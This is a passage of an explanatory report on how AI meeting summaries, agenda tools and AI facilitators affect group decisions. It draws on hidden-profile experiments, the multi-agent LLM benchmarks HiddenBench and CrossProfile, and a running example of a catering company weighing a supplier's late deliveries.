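| Read after the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Summaries had more influence when they came first, but most of that difference comes from the negative ones. Reading a positive summary first added only about 0.14 points, possibly because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product, which left little room for improvement. The catering company's email is a positive summary, so the large number in the table doesn't apply to it. That number would apply better to a summary that made Tarn look worse than Marek had.

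The original reviews influenced participants about equally whether they came first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. This is encouraging for meetings, since it suggests that a reader who then opens the transcript or asks Marek can still change their mind. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews. The managing director would have to look for the other side himself, and nothing in the email suggests there is one.

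Participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in about 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That is plausible, but someone might reasonably find four detailed reviews more helpful even if a blunt summary affected their rating more. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

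### Whether it matters that an AI wrote it

Neither preregistered experiment included the same summary without an AI label. Xu and colleagues' control group saw no summary, and Wang and colleagues compared AI summaries with individual reviews. The results therefore show that a summary can influence people, but not whether it has more or less influence than the same words from a colleague. To test this, researchers would have to give two groups the same text and tell only one that an AI had written it.

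The indirect evidence is mixed. In the search experiment, people who trusted AI more generally moved further towards the summary on several outcomes. But trust can't be assigned at random, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways. The participants who rated products often said they distrusted AI summaries, yet their ratings moved. The label may matter less than where the summary appears and how one-sided it is.

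### Summaries of a discussion

Unlike people in a meeting, the people who wrote the product reviews and search results weren't answering one another. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) came closer to a meeting in *Narratives and Perspectives*, where 144 people read simulated online discussions. Some saw an AI summary of what the commenters had argued, and some saw the percentages who agreed and disagreed. The written summaries made polarized discussions look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. The percentages made readers conform more to the majority than the comments alone did.

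This result complicates the case for reporting numbers separately from reasons. Reporting "eight in favour, two against" corrects a false impression of balance, but it may also lead an undecided reader to join the eight. A record of a decision has to include the vote if there was one. If the discussion is still open, it may be better to give the reasons first, or to leave the count out until people have formed their own view.

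Summaries may also improve a discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media in which AI summaries raised the quality of users' comments. Those users could join the conversation, as colleagues can at the next meeting.

### People who were in the room

None of the readers in these experiments had written the reviews or taken part in the discussions, and most had no personal stake in the answer. They resemble the managing director more than Elena, who heard Marek speak and can notice that "concern" is too weak a word. The experiments may therefore overstate how much a summary's wording influences people who attended, and they are better evidence about those who didn't.

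The experiments may also understate the influence on absent colleagues who read only the recap. Participants in the search experiment could read both sides on the same page, yet the summary still shifted their attitudes. On the other hand, the managing director knows his staff and can ask them questions, and he has more reason to be careful than someone rating a dog leash for a small payment. The search and product experiments measured opinions within minutes, so they can't show whether the effect would last until the next meeting.

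No published experiment seems to have tested how a summary affects attendees' memory of a meeting. The nearest evidence comes from the seven Microsoft employees who corrected recaps of their own meetings for Asthana and colleagues. Their reasons for adding or editing notes were consistent, but their reasons for deleting them varied widely. However, they were checking the text at the researchers' request and could consult the transcript, so the interviews didn't test what they would have remembered unaided.

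A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a summary's wording changes what attendees remember. Groups would hold a discussion in which one member objects to a plan. Some members would then receive a summary that records the objection in full, some would receive one that calls it a concern, and the rest would receive nothing. A few weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone what the objector had wanted and whether the group had agreed. If members who read the softened version remembered more agreement than those who read nothing, attending a meeting would protect people from the summary's influence less than it seems to. If they didn't, organizations could concentrate on the people who rely on the summary because they missed the meeting.

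## How missing evidence changes a group's choice

The catering company's email mentions nothing that counts against Tarn, so even with neutral wording it would give the managing director only one side of the evidence. Decades before AI notetakers existed, psychologists were studying groups whose members each know only part of the evidence. They use a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that no one else in the group knows.

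### Three candidates for student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose between three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as an opinion on dormitory visiting hours, which other people had rated beforehand as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had more positive attributes than the other two. In some groups every member read all the attributes, while in others each member read only ten per candidate, which the researchers picked so that Candidate B looked best.

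| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 8 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative |
| What one member read | 2 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

Together, the four members still had all eight of A's good points, two each, and the researchers had told everyone that others in the group might have different information. A thorough discussion would have shown that A was the best candidate. In a third set of groups, two members read a selection of facts that favoured B and two read one that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected these groups to share more facts because their members disagreed.

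| What members read | People who preferred A before the discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| A selection favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Selections favouring B or C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped only the groups that already had all the facts, and disagreement did not help the others. Just seven of the 38 groups with partial information chose A, and each included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

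Stasser and Titus explain this by what people mention. A fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, members of the groups with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read beforehand, but not significantly more of its bad points. This is indirect evidence because it measures what members remembered, not what they said.

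### Facts that everyone has read

In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) asked people to judge students' course grades from short descriptions, first alone and then in groups of three. A piece of information influenced the group's judgment more if all three members had read it than if only one had. But this difference disappeared once the researchers took the members' individual judgments into account. Widely held information therefore seems to influence a group mainly by shaping what each person thinks before the discussion, and the members were not aware of this.

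The facts in a recap become common knowledge among its readers, but only the people who remember an omitted fact know it. The managing director will have formed an opinion of Tarn from the 12% saving before he talks to anyone. If Gigone and Hastie's result applies here, the late deliveries will have less influence when Marek mentions them later than if they had been in the email. By the same reasoning, a good summary could help by giving all five people a fact that only Marek had noticed.

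### The size of the effect

In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which cites their work, reports that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. If that figure is an odds ratio, as is common in such comparisons, a success rate of 80% with full information would fall to about 33% with a hidden profile.

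Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two more results from the same meta-analysis. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the members' unique information the group pooled, but only at 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on such information. So whether a fact comes up at all seems to matter more than whether the group dwells on it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, similarly found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected how well groups chose between two professors. This suggests that one short sentence about the four late mornings could be more useful in a meeting summary than a fuller account of the price.

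Groups can miss the best option even when they share all the facts. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because people favour information that fits the preference they already have. They also describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) in which 28% of people who learned what other members preferred found the best option, compared with 61% of those who did not. The catering company's recap opens with "The team agreed to move to Tarn", so its reader learns the group's preference before any of the evidence.

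These figures don't show how often real meetings choose the wrong option, because researchers design hidden profiles so that the widely known facts favor it. In an office, the widely known facts may well favor the right option.

### The same task with AI agents

Researchers can easily repeat such experiments with AI models and change one condition at a time. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of AI agents. Each agent runs on a language model and receives its own selection of facts.

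In one task, the agents must choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. A summary that kept just one of these facts would leave the reader with no good reason to avoid West City.

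Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67%. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 agents improved from about 1% before discussion to 23% after it, compared with 73% when they had all the facts.

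Li and colleagues also tested a "Secretary", an agent similar to a notetaker that summarized after each round everything the others had disclosed. On 18 tasks, adding it raised accuracy from 4% to 24% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When every agent had to state all its facts in the first round, accuracy reached 93% and 98%, respectively. The agents could usually use the evidence once they had it, but the Secretary could only give them facts that another agent had already disclosed.

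### Three true facts about a scanner supplier

HiddenBench is a poor test of what a summary should keep, because its rare facts are always the useful ones, so any method that keeps rare facts will score well. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave one model only the facts that only one agent held, and it chose correctly in 91% of cases. When they gave it only the facts that every agent held, it chose correctly in 6%, compared with 35% when it had no facts.

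They therefore built a second benchmark, CrossProfile, in which rare facts can be helpful, misleading or irrelevant. It has 60 scenarios, each with four agents, three options and twelve facts. Five facts support the best option. Three are misleading, meaning they are true and relevant to the decision but favour a competing option. Four are irrelevant. In each of these three sets, either every agent knows every fact or each fact is known to only one agent. That gives eight versions of every scenario and 480 tasks in total.

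In one scenario, a hospital must choose a scanner supplier, giving equal weight to price, electrical safety and repair speed. Each favourable fact adds a point to a supplier's score, and each unfavourable fact subtracts one.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit | Ostrava +1 |
| Ostrava's engineers reach any ward within four hours | Ostrava +1 |
| Ostrava's price was about 8% below the other bids | Ostrava +1 |
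| One batch of Ostrava's scanners failed a leakage test during its previous contract | Ostrava −1 |
| Hallum passed every electrical safety inspection | Hallum +1 |
| Hallum's engineers reached 90% of callouts within two hours last year | Hallum +1 |
| Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair callouts last year | Hallum −1 |
| Hallum raised its invoice totals by 11% after the first year | Hallum −1 |

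Ostrava scores 2 and Hallum 0. A third supplier, Brightline, also scores 0, because the only fact about it is that it prints its manuals in large type. Now suppose that a summary leaves out Hallum's slow repairs, Hallum's price rise and Ostrava's low price:

> Hallum has passed every electrical safety inspection, and its engineers reached 90% of repair callouts within two hours last year. Ostrava passed every leakage test in its last audit and can reach any ward within four hours, but one batch of its scanners failed a leakage test during its previous contract.

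Hallum now leads by 2 to 1. Imel and colleagues did not test this omission, but the result follows from their scoring. A reader who compared each sentence of the summary with the transcript would find no mistake. They might notice that the summary leaves out price, one of the three criteria, but they would have no such clue about the nine-day wait, because the summary already has a sentence about Hallum's repairs. The usual measure of coverage wouldn't reveal much either, because if the summary also included the four irrelevant facts, it would contain nine of the twelve, or 75%.

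Random omissions would seldom reverse this choice. If a summary dropped each of the eight relevant facts independently with a probability of 8%, roughly the rate at which GPT-5.4 missed points in Cisco's company meetings, Hallum would overtake Ostrava in about one case in 280. At 40%, it would do so in about one case in nine. Omissions that fall mainly on one side are much more likely to reverse the choice. This could happen if one person raised all the objections to Hallum in the middle of a long discussion, where some models miss more.

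An answer in CrossProfile counts as "correct" if it agrees with the researchers' scoring. The models had to choose the supplier with the best overall record, but nobody told them how to count the points. The scoring is also crude, since a real hospital might care more about a failed safety test than about an 8% saving.

### Rules for choosing what to keep

The groups and the decision makers in these tests were all AI models. In the main experiment, the agents followed a script in which they stated every fact. Notes of the discussion then went to a separate copy of the model, which had to decide from them. The notes had a limit of 60% of the space that all the facts would need. Imel and colleagues compared five ways of filling that space:

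- Rarest first keeps the facts that the fewest agents stated.
- Earliest first keeps the facts that came up first.
- Relevance first asks the model which facts concern the stated criteria and keeps those before any others, starting with the rarest.
- Random order gives every fact the same priority.
- A written summary replaces the list of facts. The prompt tells the model to keep every distinct piece of evidence, with any uncertainty and disagreement.

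The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for the models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The last two columns show two of the eight versions, both of which include irrelevant facts, each known to one agent.

| Contents of the notes | Average, Qwen / Llama | Only the helpful facts are shared | Only the misleading facts are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64 / 63 | 22 / 18 | 97 / 97 |
| Earliest first | 61 / 62 | 96 / 96 | 26 / 31 |
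| Relevance first | 73 / 75 | 67 / 78 | 74 / 77 |
| Random order | 65 / 63 | 76 / 72 | 54 / 62 |
| Written summary | 72 / 59 | 91 / 71 | 56 / 51 |
| All facts, no limit | 73 / 73 | 91 / 85 | 54 / 56 |
| Nothing | 42 / 31 | 42 / 31 | 42 / 31 |

On average, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing facts at random. It worked almost perfectly when the rare facts were helpful and failed badly when they were misleading. Keeping the earliest facts had nearly the opposite results, partly because of the study design, in which the first speaker in every script stated all the shared facts.

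Filtering by relevance did better, with the highest average of the five methods, about the same as with the complete list of facts. But when only the misleading facts were shared, it scored 20 to 22 points below rarest first, because about two of the three misleading facts got back into the notes. Even with the researchers' own labels of which facts were relevant, the gap was 23 points for Qwen and 31 for Llama, so a better filter would not have solved this. Hallum's clean safety record is just as relevant as Ostrava's low price, so a test of relevance can't separate them.

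The filter was also more likely to miss relevant facts that counted against an option. Qwen recognized 77% of the relevant facts that favoured an option, but only 48% of those that counted against one. For Llama, the figures were 95% and 71%. A notetaker with the same weakness would be more likely to discard "late four mornings out of twenty" as irrelevant than "12% cheaper". Better models may not have this problem, since a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, recognized 99% of relevant facts overall.

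The balance of the evidence in the notes explains most of these results. Qwen chose the best option in 13.5% of cases and Llama in 10.3% when the facts kept in the notes put that option two points behind its competitor. When the best option led by two points, both models chose it in about 76% of cases, and when it led by four or more, in about 96%. Once the researchers accounted for this lead, the method used to select the facts made no detectable difference.

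This also explains why a selection could do better than the full list. When only the misleading facts were shared, the rarest-first rule kept almost all of the five supporting facts and almost none of the misleading ones. That helped the models reach the right answer, but the rule would be a bad one for minutes. A minute-taker doesn't know in advance which true facts will mislead, and members may later need a record of the case for Hallum.

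### How many people said it

Each line in the notes began with labels, such as A1 and A2, for the agents who had stated the fact. These labels influenced the decision. With all twelve facts in the notes, the evidence was identical, but Qwen was right 21 points more often when the supporting facts were shared than when each belonged to a single agent. For Llama, the difference was 14 points.

Removing the labels reduced that difference to between 7 and 8 points for both models. When only the misleading facts were shared, removing the labels raised accuracy by 14 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 24 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Reassigning the labels to facts at random, without changing the order of the lines, helped Qwen and Llama almost as much, so the position of the facts can't be the cause. But when the helpful facts were shared and the misleading ones weren't, removing the labels lowered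 Qwen's accuracy by 11 points.

A claim is often more believable when several people report it from separate evidence. In CrossProfile, the researchers gave all four agents the same sentence, so the repetition added no evidence. The same thing happens in a meeting when four colleagues repeat the 12% from Tom's proposal, because the proposal is their only source. Four cooks who each saw Tarn's van arrive late do have separate evidence. Readers can't tell which kind of agreement occurred from a summary that reads "everyone noted the saving".

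People also find repetition hard to ignore. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played 84 people recorded descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Without repetition, other participants had rated applicant D at about 60 out of 100 and B at 46. When the recording repeated some of B's good points and D's bad ones, listeners rated D at 55 and B at 56. Listeners told not to count repetitions still favored B, rating B at 60 and D at 55. The repetitions came from different voices, which might have suggested independent confirmation, but the bias also appeared in a second experiment where one speaker repeated himself.

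The record can still include Marek's name. The labels in CrossProfile gave no information about anyone's job or experience, so the experiment didn't test the effect of telling readers that an objection comes from the person who runs the kitchen. A summary can name the source of a fact without saying how many others repeated it.

### People who decide from a summary

Imel and colleagues used two small models from 2024 in all their main tests, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The models behind leading notetakers are probably far more capable. But the researchers also ran parts of the experiment on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the value of keeping rare facts again depended heavily on who held the misleading ones. A more capable model also can't recover a fact about Hallum's repairs that accurate notes leave out.

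None of these experiments asked people to make a decision from an AI meeting summary. The closest human evidence is the preferences that students in Stasser and Titus's experiment reported before any discussion. Some had read an accurate but partial account that favoured B and chosen alone, much as the managing director would. Only 25% of them preferred A, compared with 67% of the students who had read the full account.

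That comparison shows how much the selection of true facts can affect people's decisions, but it probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary summary. The researchers picked the facts to make A look bad, and the students knew nothing else about the candidates, whereas the managing director may remember Tarn from an earlier contract. To measure the effect in practice, researchers would need to give some people a notetaker's summary and others the full transcript of the same meeting, then compare their decisions.

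### Evidence that nobody mentions

The scripted agents in CrossProfile stated everything they knew, which people rarely do. Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely over two rounds of messages, and asked them to keep each reply to one or two sentences. The next table shows how often the group's majority vote was right, and how often a separate copy of the model was right when it decided from different material.

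| Model | Group's own vote | Full transcript | No notes | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 24% | 22% | 34% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32% | 34% | 37% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 26% | 36% | 90% |

All three models did worse with the complete transcript than with nothing, though for Llama the difference was small. In the discussions, the agents had apparently mentioned the misleading facts and left out the helpful ones. When the researchers searched DeepSeek's messages for the facts that only one agent held, they found just 1.7% stated in full. The search could miss a fact that an agent had paraphrased or shortened, so the true share is probably higher. Still, a summary can't include a fact that nobody mentioned, and no method of selecting notes did detectably better than another.

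Instructing agents to state their evidence before recommending anything sometimes helped where changing the notes could not. It raised Llama's accuracy with the transcript from 31% to 56%, but didn't detectably change Qwen's. With this instruction, Llama's accuracy again depended on how the notes were chosen. It was 57% with the rarest facts and 23% with the earliest.

Li and colleagues had more consistent success with a fixed procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4% to 74% for Flash-Lite.

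Nicholson and colleagues report similar evidence from people. When face-to-face groups exchanged facts before preferences, 40% solved a hidden profile, compared with 7% when they began with preferences. But sharing more facts does not guarantee a better choice. In another experiment they describe, each member argued for a different candidate, which brought out more unshared information but did not improve decisions. Experiments with AI facilitators have had a similar result. At the supplier meeting, Tom began by proposing the contract. Priya could have asked everyone what they knew about Tarn before anyone said which supplier they wanted. Any fact that came up would then at least have been in the transcript.

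## AI-written agendas and AI facilitators

After the supplier meeting, Priya has to prepare the next one. Current software can draft her agenda from the last meeting's record, then keep time and take notes during the meeting. Most information about these products comes from their makers, whose help pages describe what a tool can do but not how many people use it or how well it works.

### What current products do

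In August, the meeting-software company Fellow (2026) announced that its AI could write an agenda from a description of what a meeting needs to cover. In response to a single request, it can also add talking points to an existing agenda and rewrite or reorder the items already there.

AI-drafted agendas can draw on earlier meetings. Fellow's *AI meeting support* describes a brief that summarizes a user's previous meetings so the user knows what to follow up on. Fellow's AI also suggests talking points for each participant. In Zoom, a user can generate an agenda from a typed prompt or from the AI summary of a meeting, according to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville's user guide *Zoom*.

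A simpler function, described in Fellow's *Carry Incomplete Items Forward*, copies unfinished action items and undiscussed talking points from one meeting to the next. Users can set it to "Always", "Never" or "Ask me", which shows a button with the number of unfinished items. If Priya chose "Always", Tom's task of drafting the contract would reappear until somebody marked it as done, but the check on Tarn's delivery figures would not, because it never became an item.

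The best-documented tool for use during meetings is Facilitator, an AI agent in Microsoft Teams. According to Microsoft, it searches the invitation or the meeting notes for an agenda and posts it in the chat. If it finds none, it prompts participants to define their goals. It then shows a timer for each topic, warns the group when the meeting runs over, takes notes and lists tasks. According to an earlier Microsoft description, it also recaps decisions and open questions halfway through the meeting and again before the end.

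Facilitator puts a checkmark beside a topic once people start discussing it. If "Tarn: delivery record" were on the agenda and Tom mentioned it in passing, it could get a checkmark before anyone had looked at the figures. Somebody who prepared the next agenda from the unchecked topics would then leave it out. Microsoft's list of functions doesn't include prompting quiet members to speak, which the experiments described below tested. The closest function listed is messaging absent colleagues whose names have come up several times.

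| Function | Who sees the result | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow's AI-written agenda | People who can open the meeting's note | People who can edit the note; the AI can't change a note that its user may not edit |
| Fellow's pre-meeting brief | The user, and all attendees if the user adds it to the agenda | People who can edit the agenda, once the brief is in it |
| Zoom's AI-written agenda | Whoever schedules the meeting, then the people in it | Whoever schedules the meeting can keep, edit or improve the draft |
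| Facilitator's agenda and timer | Participants | Participants, by asking Facilitator in the chat |
| Facilitator's notes and tasks | Participants, except those from outside the organization | Participants can edit the notes during and after the meeting |

Starting Facilitator requires a paid licence, and only organizers and presenters can turn it on or off during the meeting. Apart from these restrictions, most people who see these drafts can also correct them. But the Microsoft employees who corrected recaps of their own meetings found it harder to add what was missing than to edit what was there. The same may be true of agendas, since an agenda with four sensible items doesn't look incomplete.

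### How a missing point stays missing

When a tool drafts agendas from summaries, the action items in one summary make up much of the next agenda, which influences what people talk about and therefore what the next summary can contain. The late deliveries were not among the action items, so unless somebody mentions them at the next meeting, even a perfect summary of that meeting will leave them out.

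Small losses add up over several meetings. Suppose a point has a probability *p* of being kept in each round, where a round is one summary and the agenda drafted from it. The probability that it remains after *n* rounds is *p*ⁿ. The next table uses invented values of *p*.

| Chance of surviving one round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
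| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 17% | 3% |

If the summary keeps 95% of points and the agenda keeps 95% of those, about 90% survive each round. At that rate, a team that meets weekly would lose about four points in ten within five weeks.

The calculation assumes that all points have the same chance of surviving, that this chance stays the same from round to round, and that a lost point never comes back. The first assumption is certainly wrong. Suppose half of the points always survive and the other, more fragile half survive each round with probability 0.8. The average in the first round is still 0.9. After five rounds, 66% of all points remain, more than the 59% in the table, but only 33% of the fragile ones do. A remark like "let's check those delivery figures" is probably more fragile than a task with an owner and a deadline.

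A point may also be more likely to survive once it is on an agenda, because the group discusses it again or the software automatically copies it forward. Carrying items forward therefore protects the points that the first summary recorded as tasks, but not the points it missed.

A member can break the loop by raising the matter again. If *a*ₙ is the probability that the point is on the record after *n* rounds, and *r* is the probability that someone restores a missing point in any one round, then

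*a*ₙ₊₁ = *p a*ₙ + *r*(1 − *a*ₙ)

With *p* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.2, the point has a 42% chance of being on the record after five rounds, instead of 17%. In the long run, that chance settles at *r*/(1 − *p* + *r*), or 40%, instead of falling to zero. So even an occasional reminder makes a large difference. But *r* partly depends on the summary, because Marek is less likely to reopen a question if the summary lists it as settled.

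Software can make this easier. Fellow's *Collaboratively Build Agendas In Advance* encourages attendees to add their own talking points before a meeting, and each point shows the icon of the person who added it. Marek could add "Tarn late on four of twenty mornings" without asking Priya or interrupting anyone. The loop also ends if Priya works from the transcript instead of the summary, or if Tarn's van is late again and everybody notices.

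No study described here followed points from one meeting to the next, so realistic values of *p* and *r* are unknown. The 92% coverage that Cisco's team measured for GPT-5.4 is not an estimate of *p*, because it applies to a single summary, not to an agenda made from one. Many points should also disappear, since the group has dealt with them. Human minute-takers create the same loop. If Priya wrote her agendas from memory, she might lose as many points as the software does, and Tom's contract might be one of them.

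### Two experiments on AI facilitators

An AI facilitator can intervene before any summary exists, when members can still mention facts they've kept to themselves. Two large randomized experiments tested this with hidden profiles, with different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each group held 30 facts in total. With each positive fact counted as +1 and each negative one as −1, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2, but the facts each member received made Myloria look best. The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice in a text chat.

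The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, some had another participant as facilitator, and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about the cities, and both had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

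Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. In 61% of the groups with the AI, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without help. The AI may have achieved this by calling on people directly, which it did in 68% of its messages and the human facilitators did in 25% of theirs. Some participants found these calls useful, but one felt "singled out", and people rated the AI as more distracting than the human facilitators. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans.

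The additional facts didn't lead to better decisions. Eldoron, the best city, was chosen by 31% of groups without help, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the AI. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen if it had added up the facts its members mentioned. By that rule, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups and 60% of the groups without help would have picked Eldoron. Most groups that had enough evidence on the screen to favor Eldoron still chose another city.

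*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear improvement. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people each chose one of three candidates for a university job. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members knew four of them, and each member privately knew two more. Participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional".

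The AI facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, could do three things: summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too early. It worked in steps:

1. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
2. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that type. Otherwise it stayed silent.
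3. If another participant had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

One third of the three-person groups had a shared AI facilitator whose messages everyone saw, one third had a private AI facilitator for each member, and the rest had none. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each AI condition. The odds of success were about 2.7 times as high with either kind of facilitator, but the 95% confidence interval for each runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions about usefulness. Some of those with a private facilitator disliked that their colleagues were getting different messages.

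### Why the results differ

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' facts before the discussion | All favoured the same wrong city | Each member's favoured a different candidate |
| How to identify the best option | Participants weighed the facts themselves | Participants counted "exceptional" ratings |
| When the AI posted | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
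| What the AI did | Asked for facts, kept track of pros and cons | Summaries, prompts to quiet members, counterarguments |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the best city as the group's choice | All three members voted for the best candidate |
| Success without AI | 31% | 32.6% |
| Success with AI | 23% | 56.5% |

The better timing and the counterarguments may well have helped, as Córdova and colleagues suggest. But the experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the AI, and no group tried one facilitator on the other's task.

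The task was probably easier in the hiring experiment. Each group had three members who leaned towards different candidates, so one member must have favoured the right candidate from the start. In the city experiment, nobody began with a reason to argue for Eldoron, and new facts had to change a preference that all five members shared. The hiring groups also knew the rule for turning facts into a decision, so once the ratings were in the chat, they only had to count.

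The amount of information shared does not fully explain the groups' success rates. Hiring groups without AI mentioned an average of 1.7 of the right candidate's six private attributes. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned 2.3, and those with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase. Yet both AI conditions had the same success rate.

How often the groups agreed changed more. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators, and 4.75 times as high with shared ones, as with no AI. With 46 groups in each condition, those ratios correspond to the counts in the first row below, and the other rows follow by subtraction.

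| Groups, out of 46 | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among the unanimous groups, 65% were right without AI, and 70% and 68% with it. The AI made agreement much more common but hardly changed the chance that an agreed choice was right. This helps explain the difference between the studies. In the city experiment, about 90% of groups reported their decision unanimously, so an AI that mainly helped people agree would have had little room to improve the results. Some of the split hiring groups may also have had a majority for the right candidate, which the city experiment would have counted as a success.

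More agreement is still useful. Compared with the groups without AI, each AI condition produced 11 more unanimous right choices and only three or four more unanimous wrong ones. If a company needs a decision and would otherwise have to hold another meeting, the extra right choices outweigh the extra wrong ones. But agreement is a benefit only when the choice is right, and a split vote is at least a sign that the question may need more work. If an AI had persuaded Marek to go along with the others at the catering company, the email's statement that "the team agreed" would have been true, but Tarn would have been no more punctual.

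Neither experiment compared the AI with a professional facilitator. The human facilitators in the city experiment were ordinary participants with written instructions. Alsobay and colleagues found that professionals in the United States typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. At that price, the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator for most meetings is no facilitator.

### Counterarguments in groups of unequal rank

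Marek could object to the contract because he runs the kitchen. A trainee who had noticed the same late deliveries might have kept quiet. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether an AI that argues against the majority helps people in that position. They put 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won, and juniors one worth 15,000, plus another 5,000 if the seniors thought they deserved it. (Everyone received 20,000 in the end.)

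The groups discussed in a text chat whom to promote and which contract partner to choose. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer stability and gave the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious option. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view about once every eight messages.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI |
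|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

The increase in psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished for it, was not statistically significant for either rank. Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for both ranks. With only 12 juniors, the study may have been too small to detect a real improvement in safety. One junior commented, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

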